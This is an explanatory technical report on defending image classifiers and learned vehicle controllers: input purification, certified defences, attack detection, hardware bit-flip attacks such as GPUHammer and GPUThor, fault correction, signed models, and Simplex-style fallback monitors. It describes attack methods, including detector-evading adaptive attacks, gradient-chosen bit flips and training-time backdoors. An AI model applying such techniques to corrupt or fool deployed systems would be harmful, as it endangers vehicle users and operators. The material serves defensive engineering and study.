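Diffusion models, which many image generators use, clean images more thoroughly. They learn to remove noise in small steps. The system first adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes all the noise. DiffPure is the best-known version of this defense.

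Testing diffusion cleaning properly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker needs the gradient through every step of a long random process. Early tests approximated this gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute it exactly without using more memory for each additional step, and warns that results from weaker attacks may reflect the limits of the test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes its own cleaning method, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion cleaning. The paper's own evaluation instead uses 200 PGD steps and averages each gradient over 20 random runs, for a total of 4,000 gradient calculations per picture.

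The robustness of diffusion cleaning fell under better attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that put it at 45.83%. In a small test for *Keep It Real* (2025), the robustness of a cleaner with only nine steps was 14.1% on 64 pictures. The test took two days on two powerful graphics processors. The 14.1% is a worst-case estimate, and the random noise alone can cause some of the errors. Even so, diffusion cleaning no longer looks better than good adversarial training against a fully informed attacker.

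Cleaning is more useful against attackers who have to work on a substitute model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to fool one network and passed them to others. They allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The table shows how many pictures the receiving network misclassified:

| Receiving network | Simple attack | Attack with momentum | Strong newer attack (GRA) |
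|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (VGG-16) | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Network with a learned denoiser | 5.9% | 17.9% | 73.6% |
| Network with diffusion cleaning | 8.7% | 13.3% | 41.3% |

The adversarially trained network made nearly the same number of errors under both weaker attacks, so it would probably make most of those errors without any attack. Of the three defences, the learned denoiser did best against the simple attack and worst against the strong one. A defence tested only against simple transferred attacks may therefore protect much less than its results suggest.

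Diffusion cleaning is too slow for most vehicle functions. It can take up to several hundred steps, according to *NADD* (2026). If each step took 15 milliseconds, 100 steps would take 1.5 seconds, which is barely fast enough for reading speed limits and far too slow for steering. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate input cleaning generally as suitable for real-time use, but give DiffPure only 2 out of 5 for overall suitability to autonomous systems. Stickers are also much harder to remove than faint noise, because a cleaner that erases bold shapes could erase the number on the sign too.

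In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) use a small filter to sharpen the picture slightly before the attacker reaches it. This cut the success rate of transferred attacks with a chosen wrong label from 10.7% to 4.1%. The filter is fast enough for any camera. It could help against someone who alters pictures on their way from the camera to the computer, but a sticker on a sign is already there when the camera takes the picture.

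### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) presented a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. It makes four copies of each picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, adds random noise and small shifts, and feeds all four to one network together. It also takes a separate prediction from each of several layers inside the network. When an attack makes the final layer respond to a dog as if it were a car, the earlier layers often still respond to it as a dog.

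A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions by subtracting each predictor's highest score from all of its scores, then subtracting each label's highest remaining score from all of that label's scores, and finally taking the median or another middle-ranking value for each label. Suppose one predictor gives "80" a score of 5 and "30" a score of 3, a second gives them 4 and 2, and an attacker has driven the third predictor's scores to 1 and 50. A plain average picks "30". After the subtractions, the scores for "80" and "30" are 0 and −2 from each of the first two predictors, and −49 and 0 from the third. The medians are 0 for "80" and −2 for "30", so CrossMax picks "80".

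Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that their own attack reduced the accuracy to almost zero.

That attack contained an error. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and the limit of 8/255 was applied in each round to the change from the previous round's picture, not from the original. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is easily visible. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the critics acknowledged it. With the limit applied correctly and a stronger version of the defence, Fort measured an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

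The critics corrected their paper in February 2025. Their new attack stays within the limit and reduces accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The two sides disagree about how much robustness is left, but even Fort's figure is less than half of the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list, mistook an altered picture of a house for a road, just as the model had. Two selected pictures are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect in their own test. They put the share of such pictures at roughly 10%, too small to explain a drop of 34 percentage points. The defence does make attacks harder, but tests with AutoAttack greatly overestimated its strength.

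### Limiting how fast the output can change

A certificate avoids arguments about the quality of an attack. One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. Such a network satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, calculated over all pixels together, and K is the network's greatest sensitivity. K is at most the product of the layers' own sensitivities. Ten layers that can each double a difference could increase it 1,024 times, so designers usually limit each layer to 1.

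If the leading label is ahead by m points, no change shorter than m/(√2·K) can alter the predicted label. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the leading label's score falls while the runner-up's rises. With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the certificate covers changes up to 0.35.

These networks need only one pass per picture, so they meet the same deadlines as ordinary ones. But they also react less to real differences, which makes them less accurate. They can certify only changes of small length, and changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 already gives a length of 1.7.

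Limited sensitivity is better suited to controllers that use a few sensor readings. If a steering controller turns the wheels by at most 2 degrees per metre of error in the car's position, a false shift of 10 centimetres changes the steering angle by at most 0.2 degrees. Because the shift is a physical distance, an engineer can compare it with the errors that a sensor could produce. The limit applies to each control cycle, though, so a false reading that persists can still steer the car out of its lane.

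### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a similar certificate for any network. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. If the attacker makes a small change, most of the possible noisy copies could also have come from the original picture, so each label's share cannot change much.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change shorter than

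R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is 1.28, because a standard normal variable lies below 1.28 with a probability of 90%. At 0.1 it is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

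The system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.23. At 15 milliseconds per copy, 100 copies take 1.5 seconds one after another, so smoothing needs parallel hardware or a task that can tolerate the delay.

The certificate holds however much the attacker knows, but it does not cover stickers. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of about three brightness steps (3/255) to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, and less than half a step per pixel on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A sticker that covers 2% of the larger picture and changes the pixels there by half the full range produces a change with a length of about 27, more than 40 times the radius.

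### PatchCleanser: cover every place where a sticker could be

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, takes the sticker itself as the budget. The attacker may change one small area in any way, at any position, but nothing else. The system keeps a set of masks, each of which blanks out part of the picture, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers the sticker wherever it is. The method has two rounds:

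1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the masked pictures. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all these doubly masked pictures keep that mask's label, it outputs that label. If no such mask passes the test, it outputs the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks when there is no sticker. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to such a picture, and mask C covers the whole sticker. The network then labels the picture correctly under C. So if all the labels in the first round agree, they must all be correct.

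An attacker who knows how this defense works still cannot change the result. A wrong minority label never passes the second round, because one of the additional masks is C, which hides the sticker and restores the correct label. If C is in the minority, its label passes, because it stays correct under every additional mask. If C is in the majority, the majority label is correct and no wrong label passes.

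On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct answer for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. These 2022 figures show that a guarantee against a sticker-like attack is possible with little loss of accuracy. The method does not fully cover the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who put several stickers on a stop sign. Covering more than one sticker requires masks for every combination of positions, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

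With 36 masks and 15 milliseconds per picture, the first round takes 540 milliseconds, and each mask that disagrees can add about another 540. This is fast enough for reading speed limits if few masks disagree, but too slow for emergency braking. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give PatchCleanser 4.5 out of 5, although they rate certified defences in general as only moderately suitable for real-time use. The lower rating seems more accurate for a small on-board computer.

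Later methods extend masking to object detectors, which matter more for avoiding collisions. ObjectSeeker, from 2023, divides the picture along horizontal and vertical lines, hides one side at a time and runs the detector on the rest. A sticker on the hidden side cannot affect the detection of objects on the other side. The reported certified robustness is two to six times that of earlier work, with a loss of about one percentage point in ordinary performance. The guarantee is weakest when the sticker is on the object itself, because a mask that hides the sticker may hide much of the object too. It also covers only attacks that make an object disappear, so an attacker could still make the car brake for an object that does not exist.

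### Detecting an attack and declining to answer

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong, without finding the right label, so that the system can decline to answer. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues found detectors or systems that combine detection and repair in more than half of the defence papers published since 2023. One of these systems, UNMASK, checks whether the parts of an object fit its label. It detected up to 96.75% of attacks and restored the correct label in up to 93% of cases.

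Such rates are convincing only if the attacker also tried to fool the detector. An informed attacker adds the detector's alarm score D to the objective and minimises

L( f(x + δ), y* ) + λ · D(x + δ)

where y* is the label the attacker wants and λ sets how much weight the attack puts on avoiding the alarm. One of the nine papers that Athalye and colleagues examined proposed a way to recognise adversarial examples, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5%.

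Tramèr has since proved that detecting altered pictures is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector and classifier together either reject or correctly label every picture within a distance ε of a normal picture x, and always accept x itself. Given an altered picture within ε/2 of x, a computer could search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because x is in that area. The picture it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct. A perfect detector for distances up to 8/255 would therefore give a perfect classifier for distances up to 4/255, although the search could take impossibly long. Nobody has built a classifier that comes close to this on ordinary pictures, so very high detection rates deserve suspicion.

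Evidence from outside the picture makes a detector harder to fool. Time-Travel, another system that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe, compares the current view with older pictures of the same place. It caught all the recent attacks on traffic signs in its developers' test. An attacker would have to alter the stored pictures as well as the sign. But a road authority can also change a sign, so the system needs a way to recognise new limits.

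Certificates also take less computation if the system may decline to answer. PatchCleanser can stop after its first round and raise an alarm if the network's predictions differ between masks. This guarantee requires the network to be right under each mask alone, rather than under every pair of masks. One mask always hides the sticker, so the network gives the correct label under it, and a different label under any other mask sets off the alarm. With 36 masks, the check always takes about half a second. Such an alarm is enough for speed assistance, because the driver can take over, but a self-driving car needs another way to carry on.

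## How are the chips and memory beneath a model hardened?

Filters, votes and certificates all depend on the computer storing the model's weights and calculating with them correctly. Radiation, defective chips and attackers can cause errors in both by changing individual bits, the zeros and ones that make up every stored number.

### What one changed bit can do

Many programs store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction m. The weight is

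w = ± 2^(E − 127) · (1 + m)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and m is zero. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 128 to E, raising it to 254. The weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and outweighs everything else the network calculates. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change the weight by only 0.00000006.

Small on-board computers often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, which limits the damage a flipped bit can do. Even flipping the top bit changes a weight by only 128 steps, for example from 3 to −125.

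*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that even these networks are fragile if an attacker chooses which bits to flip. In an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights, flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used gradients to find the most harmful bits, much as an evasion attack uses them to find the most harmful pixels. Flipping 13 of these bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that survives thousands of random faults in a test may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses a few.

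### GPUHammer

An attacker also needs a way to flip the bits. One way is Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to one row of memory cells makes charge leak from nearby cells until some change value. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce this effect in the memory of a discrete graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. They found eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation processor, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

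They used four of these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit, and each cut every classifier's accuracy to about 0.1% or less, from as high as 80.3% before the attack. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers report the worst result from 50 attempts per network, but about eight attempts were usually enough.

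The attack works only if the attacker's program runs on the same processor as the model and error correction is switched off. This is hard to arrange in a car that runs only its manufacturer's software, but a factory that runs its models on shared cloud processors is more exposed.

NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch on error-correcting memory, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson, a family of small computers used in robots, among the products the advice covers. On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

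### How error-correcting memory works, and what it misses

A common error-correcting code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every data bit belongs to an odd number of selections, and no two data bits belong to the same combination of selections. When the memory controller reads the data, it counts again to find which checks fail.

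Suppose bit A belongs to selections 1, 2 and 3, bit B to 1, 4 and 5, and bit C to 2, 4 and 6. If two bits in a selection flip, the changes cancel out and its check passes.

| Flipped bits | Failed checks | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Finds that only A fits this pattern and flips it back |
| A and B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Reports an error it cannot correct, because no single bit causes an even number of failures |
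| A, B and C | 3, 5, 6 | Flips a fourth, correct bit that fits this pattern, and raises no alarm |

The code works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same 64 bits twice. A single particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so designers often assign neighbouring cells to different 64-bit groups.

Lin, Qu and colleagues overcame this protection with a stronger attack in *GPUThor* (2026). The attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. With error correction switched on, it caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000, and each error stops every program on the processor until someone resets it. The attack also gave them full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker replace the model file directly.

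The researchers tested four workstation processors from one generation, and the attack worked on all of them, though error correction could be switched on only on the A6000. They found no bit flips on the newer processors they tried or on those with other types of memory. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, but there is no patch. OSG (2026), a research-computing network, summarises the new advice as keeping error correction on, restricting the graphics processor's access to the host's memory, watching the error counts, and reviewing who shares the processor. Lin and colleagues add that a complete defence needs better hardware, such as stronger error-correcting codes or memory that counts how often a program accesses each row.

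Error correction is still worth having because it stops the simpler attack and most random memory faults. But losing the processor that runs a drone's vision model could be as dangerous as a wrong output, so the drone also needs a planned response to errors that the controller detects but cannot correct.

Adding eight check bits to every 64 bits of data increases storage by 12.5%. For 8-bit weights, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes protecting only the sign bits, because errors there do the most damage. This reduces the extra storage to 1.6% but leaves the other seven bits of each weight unprotected. *RangeGuard* (2026) instead proposes approximate correction, which limits the size of an error without restoring the exact number.

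### Repeating the calculation

Lockstep processors can detect calculation errors that error-correcting memory does not, such as a wrong sum of two correct numbers. They run the same program on two cores, and a circuit compares the cores' outputs in every clock cycle. Designers often run the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that a brief disturbance in the power supply hits the two at different points in the program.

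Lockstep detects any fault that changes the output of only one core. When the cores disagree, the system has to stop, repeat the calculation or switch to a backup. Lockstep does not detect a corrupted weight, because both cores read the same data and produce the same wrong result.

Triple modular redundancy runs a computation three times and takes a majority vote, so it can correct an error as well as detect it, but it adds 200% to the computation. Designers can reduce this overhead by triplicating only the most sensitive layers, which they find by injecting artificial faults into each layer and measuring how often the network's final answer changes. If a layer takes 5% of the computation and causes 40% of the harmful faults, triplicating it adds 10% to the computation and removes those 40%.

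The measured savings are less impressive. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) cites a method that detects about 60% of harmful faults by duplicating only vulnerable calculations, which requires 30% more computation. Triplicating the same calculations would require about 60% more computation and would also correct the errors.

### Ranger: keep values within their normal range

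The same paper presents Ranger, which uses the fact that harmful faults usually produce very large values. It works in three steps:

1. Before the model goes into service, it processes 20% of the training data, and a program records the highest and lowest output of each activation layer. These layers determine how strongly each neuron responds.
2. The program adds these limits to the network after each activation layer and after certain simple operations that follow it.
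3. In use, any value beyond a limit is replaced by the limit itself.

Suppose the highest normal value is 10, and a fault changes a value from 2 to 1,026. Ranger reduces it to 10. This is still wrong, but networks usually tolerate errors of that size.

Ranger's developers injected random single-bit faults into the calculations of six image classifiers. Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the classification from 14.92% to 0.44%. When two to five bits flipped at once, it reduced the share of harmful cases in two of the classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%. Ranger added 0.53% to the computation on average and did not reduce accuracy.

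A steering model must output an exact angle rather than a label, so even small errors can matter. In one steering model, Ranger reduced the share of harmful faults from 24.98% to 0.49%. In another, the share fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, because the model's final conversion to radians magnified small deviations. After the developers retrained this model to output degrees, tighter limits cut the share from 22.54% to 2.9%, but the model's average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

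These figures apply to random faults in calculations, and Ranger's developers assumed that error correction protects the memory. Ranger does much worse against bit flips chosen by an attacker in 8-bit networks, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026). An 8-bit network already limits each layer's outputs to a fixed range, and Ranger's limits matched that range in 91% of the activation layers tested. The attack pushes some outputs to the edge of the range for every input, so Ranger does not clip them.

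Aegis, a defence that lets a network produce its output from intermediate layers, did no better. The 2019 attack had needed up to 38.4 times as many bit flips against it, but the new attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in every run, with a median of six flips.

### Checksums on calculations

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a checksum can verify the result without repeating the multiplication. If C = A·B, then

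(column sums of A) · B = column sums of C

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of C. If a fault turns the 50 into 114, the second column of C adds up to 136, which is 64 too much. A similar check on the rows shows that the error is in the second row, so the computer can subtract 64 and restore the 50.

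For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a billion products and the column check only a million more. The column sums of the weights should be calculated in advance from a clean copy, because sums calculated from corrupt weights put the same error on both sides of the equation and the check passes. Calculations with fractions involve rounding, so the check has to tolerate small differences and can miss small faults.

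*A Low-cost Fault Corrector* compares several methods. Coverage is the share of harmful faults that a method catches:

| Method | Coverage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | 100% | 200% |
| Detector for unusually large values | 99.5% | 74.48% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |
| Duplicating vulnerable calculations | about 60% | 30% |
| Checksums on convolution layers | 29.98% | less than 8% |

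Ranger's developers made this comparison using figures from different experiments, and they estimated the checksum figure themselves. That figure is low because the checksums covered only one type of layer, so it doesn't show that checksums work poorly on the layers they cover. The detector for large values also raised false alarms more than 30% of the time.

### Checking and reloading the stored weights

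A computer can also check the weights while they are in memory. The manufacturer calculates a hash, a short number derived from all the weights, and stores it with the model. The vehicle regularly recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. A cryptographic hash is designed so that nobody can find a change to the weights that leaves the hash the same. A simple sum is faster to calculate, but an attacker can defeat it by raising one weight by 64 and lowering another by 64.

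In principle, a cryptographic hash detects changes to any number of bits in the stored weights. The 93 million bits in Rakin and colleagues' example are about 12 megabytes, which take about 12 milliseconds to check at 1 gigabyte per second. The computer can spread this work over several control cycles. After a change, the model may give wrong answers until the next check.

If the hashes differ, the computer reloads the weights from a protected copy without waiting for the next scheduled reload. Reloading doesn't help for long if an attacker can flip the same bits again, so the system should stop using the model after repeated failures.

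### Signed models and protected environments

A hash gives no protection if an attacker can replace both the model and the stored hash. To solve this, the manufacturer signs the hash with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a changed model.

The program that checks the signature also needs protection. With secure boot, the chip contains a small program and a key that nobody can change after manufacture. When the car starts, this program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the software that loads the model. The car should also reject old versions, because an outdated model with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

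Secure boot and signatures check the model when the computer loads it. A trusted execution environment also protects the model while it runs by keeping its code and data in memory that other programs, including the operating system, cannot access. The environment can also prove to a remote computer which software it has loaded, which is called attestation.

*MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) describes the limits of trusted execution environments. Attestation covers only what the environment loaded, so it does not reveal later changes. Attackers can still exploit programming errors inside the environment, and they can cause faults through Rowhammer or by manipulating the chip's voltage.

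The MVTEE system runs several variants of a model in separate protected environments. The variants perform the same mathematical function but use different software libraries, compilers or sequences of operations. MVTEE divides the network into parts, and a monitor compares the variants' results after selected parts. One known attack, for example, flips a bit in a widely used library for matrix calculations. A variant that uses another library would give a different result, and the monitor would detect the disagreement.

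Qin and Gu split each of seven image classifiers into five parts and measured the cost of running three variants of some parts:

| Parts with three variants | Increase in delay | Pictures per second, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19–129% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |
| Three | 64–176% | 0.4 to 0.6 times |

The system can process more pictures per second than the original if each part of the network works on a different picture at the same time. That suits a cloud service, but a vehicle has to wait for the result of the current picture, so the figures in the table are a better guide for a vehicle. Qin and Gu measured speed in detail but support the design's security mainly by analysing known software flaws, so there is no detection rate to compare with the overhead.

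### A correct chip and a deceptive picture

None of these protections helps when the chip works correctly but the image is deceptive. Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign with Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on it, and the model reads it as "Speed Limit 45". The memory returns the right weights, both lockstep cores calculate the same result, the checksums match and the model's signature is valid. MVTEE's variants also give the same wrong answer, because they all compute the same function.

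A signature check also doesn't detect a backdoor that an attacker planted during training, because the signature proves only that the manufacturer approved the weights, and the manufacturer may not have known what the model had learned.

### Silent errors during training

Hardware can also corrupt a model before anyone signs it. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without an error message. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that such events could affect training every one to two weeks.

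Training a sign reader takes far fewer chips. If errors are proportional to the number of chips, a system with a thousandth as many would have one error in 19 to 38 years of continuous training. But this average can be misleading. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the errors usually come from defective hardware, so a developer who rents a defective chip may get wrong results repeatedly.

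The same paper found that these errors can leave the training loss looking similar while the weights drift towards a different solution, so a normal loss curve does not prove that the hardware worked. It is unknown how much this drift would affect a sign reader or a controller.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes checking each weight update for signs of corruption and repeating the latest training step if the update looks harmful. This limited the damage in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. But *TrainSDC* points out that the largest deviations are not always the most harmful, since some fade as training continues while other errors distort later updates. A detector that looks only for sudden jumps could therefore miss some lasting damage.

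Several of the other protections also work during training. Error-correcting memory protects the changing weights, and checksums can verify the matrix products. DRACO gives the same calculation to several workers to catch compromised ones. This would also expose a defective chip, but tolerating even one bad worker takes three times the computation. Ranger's fixed limits are less suitable, because the normal range of values shifts as the network learns. A hash can protect saved copies of the model but not the weights in use, since every training step changes them.

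## Can a simple trusted controller contain a learned one that fails?

None of the protections described so far can guarantee that a learned model's output is always right. Engineers therefore also keep a simpler controller ready to take over, so that the machine stays safe when the model is wrong.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a fallback controller that does less but that engineers have verified. In every control cycle, a monitor decides which controller's command goes to the actuators. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses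 that the design limits the learned controller's authority but does not verify it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Commands to a machine are harder to check because there is often no single right one, so Sha's monitor checks only whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine stable after the command.

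### Switching while recovery is still possible

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller can only brake. It brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the distance it needs to stop is

15 · 0.2 + 15² / (2 · 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The fallback can prevent a collision as long as the obstacle is beyond this distance. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use the term "recoverable region" for the set of all states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe.

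The monitor has to predict one cycle ahead because it cannot intervene before the next check. Suppose it checks ten times per second and the obstacle is 24 m away. If the learned controller holds its speed, the car will be 22.5 m from the obstacle at the next check, which is enough room to stop. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², the car will be 22.49 m away but will need 22.57 m to stop. The monitor therefore accepts the first command and brakes in response to the second. This check doesn't depend on why the learned controller issued the command, so the guarantee covers backdoors and altered road signs as well as ordinary mistakes.

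The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the values the monitor assumes. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 m/s². A monitor that still assumes 6 m/s² could wait until the obstacle is 21.75 m away before intervening, and the car would hit it at about 31 km/h.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works under every fault the designers have assumed. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the backup can fly it. Neither controller is learned. *GURU* (2026) lists further uses of the approach in flight control and spacecraft.

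### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design with neural networks on two real machines. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divided one chip into two isolated computers. One ran the network, while the other ran the monitor and fallback controller and commanded the motors.

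On the first machine, the network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network's commands made the pole less stable. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and then returned control to the network. The slowest complete calculation took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. As it neared a wall or obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an intruder. The fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. However, the simulated intruder could not reach the isolated half of the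 chip, and the researchers set the safety distances by experiment rather than by proof.

### Returning control and retraining the network

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues' neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically, and retrains it while the fallback controller is running.

The condition for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers would alternate rapidly. In Phan and colleagues' simulation of a small rover, when the rover is moving at top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

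Meanwhile, the network keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. A program simulates each proposal for one step, penalises those that would take the rover out of the recoverable region, and adjusts the network's weights. After about 71,000 updates, the researchers tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, which made the task easier.

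Retraining can be fast enough to use during operation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports experiments in which retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a control cycle, after the network could have taken over again.

But an attacker who can provoke a switch to the fallback can influence which situations the network learns from in service. This cannot break the safety guarantee, because the monitor still checks every command, but it could make the network worse at its task. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by collecting the data and testing the retrained network before installing it.

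### Shields

The trusted part can also correct individual commands without taking over. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) proposed a filter that does this, called a shield. A program calculates the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified, finite-state model of the machine. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which no action is sure to avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks all actions that could lead to a marked state.

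Suppose a robot moves up to three cells per step and can change its speed by one cell before each step. If it brakes from a speed of three, it moves two cells, then one, then none, so it needs three free cells. If it first holds its speed for one step, it needs six. The shield therefore lets it hold its speed only when at least six cells are free.

The proof covers every possible sequence of actions in the model, whatever the learned controller proposes. However, the number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities in the model. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states, so a shield for a complex machine needs a coarse model. The proof holds for the real machine only if that model covers everything the machine can do.

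### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions do the same job for quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. If h is positive at the start and the machine always obeys the inequality, h can never become negative. When the learned controller's command violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

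For the car, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop:

h = d − 0.2·v − v²/12

With α = 1 per second, the inequality then limits the acceleration to

u ≤ (h − v) / (0.2 + v/6)

At 15 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 36.75 m | 15 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 29.25 m | 7.5 m | −2.8 m/s² |
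| 21.75 m | 0 m | −5.6 m/s² |

The filter slows the car gradually, whereas the Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. Both depend on an accurate model of the car. Phan and colleagues point out that one related filter, which learns from data how commands affect safety, gives no formal guarantee.

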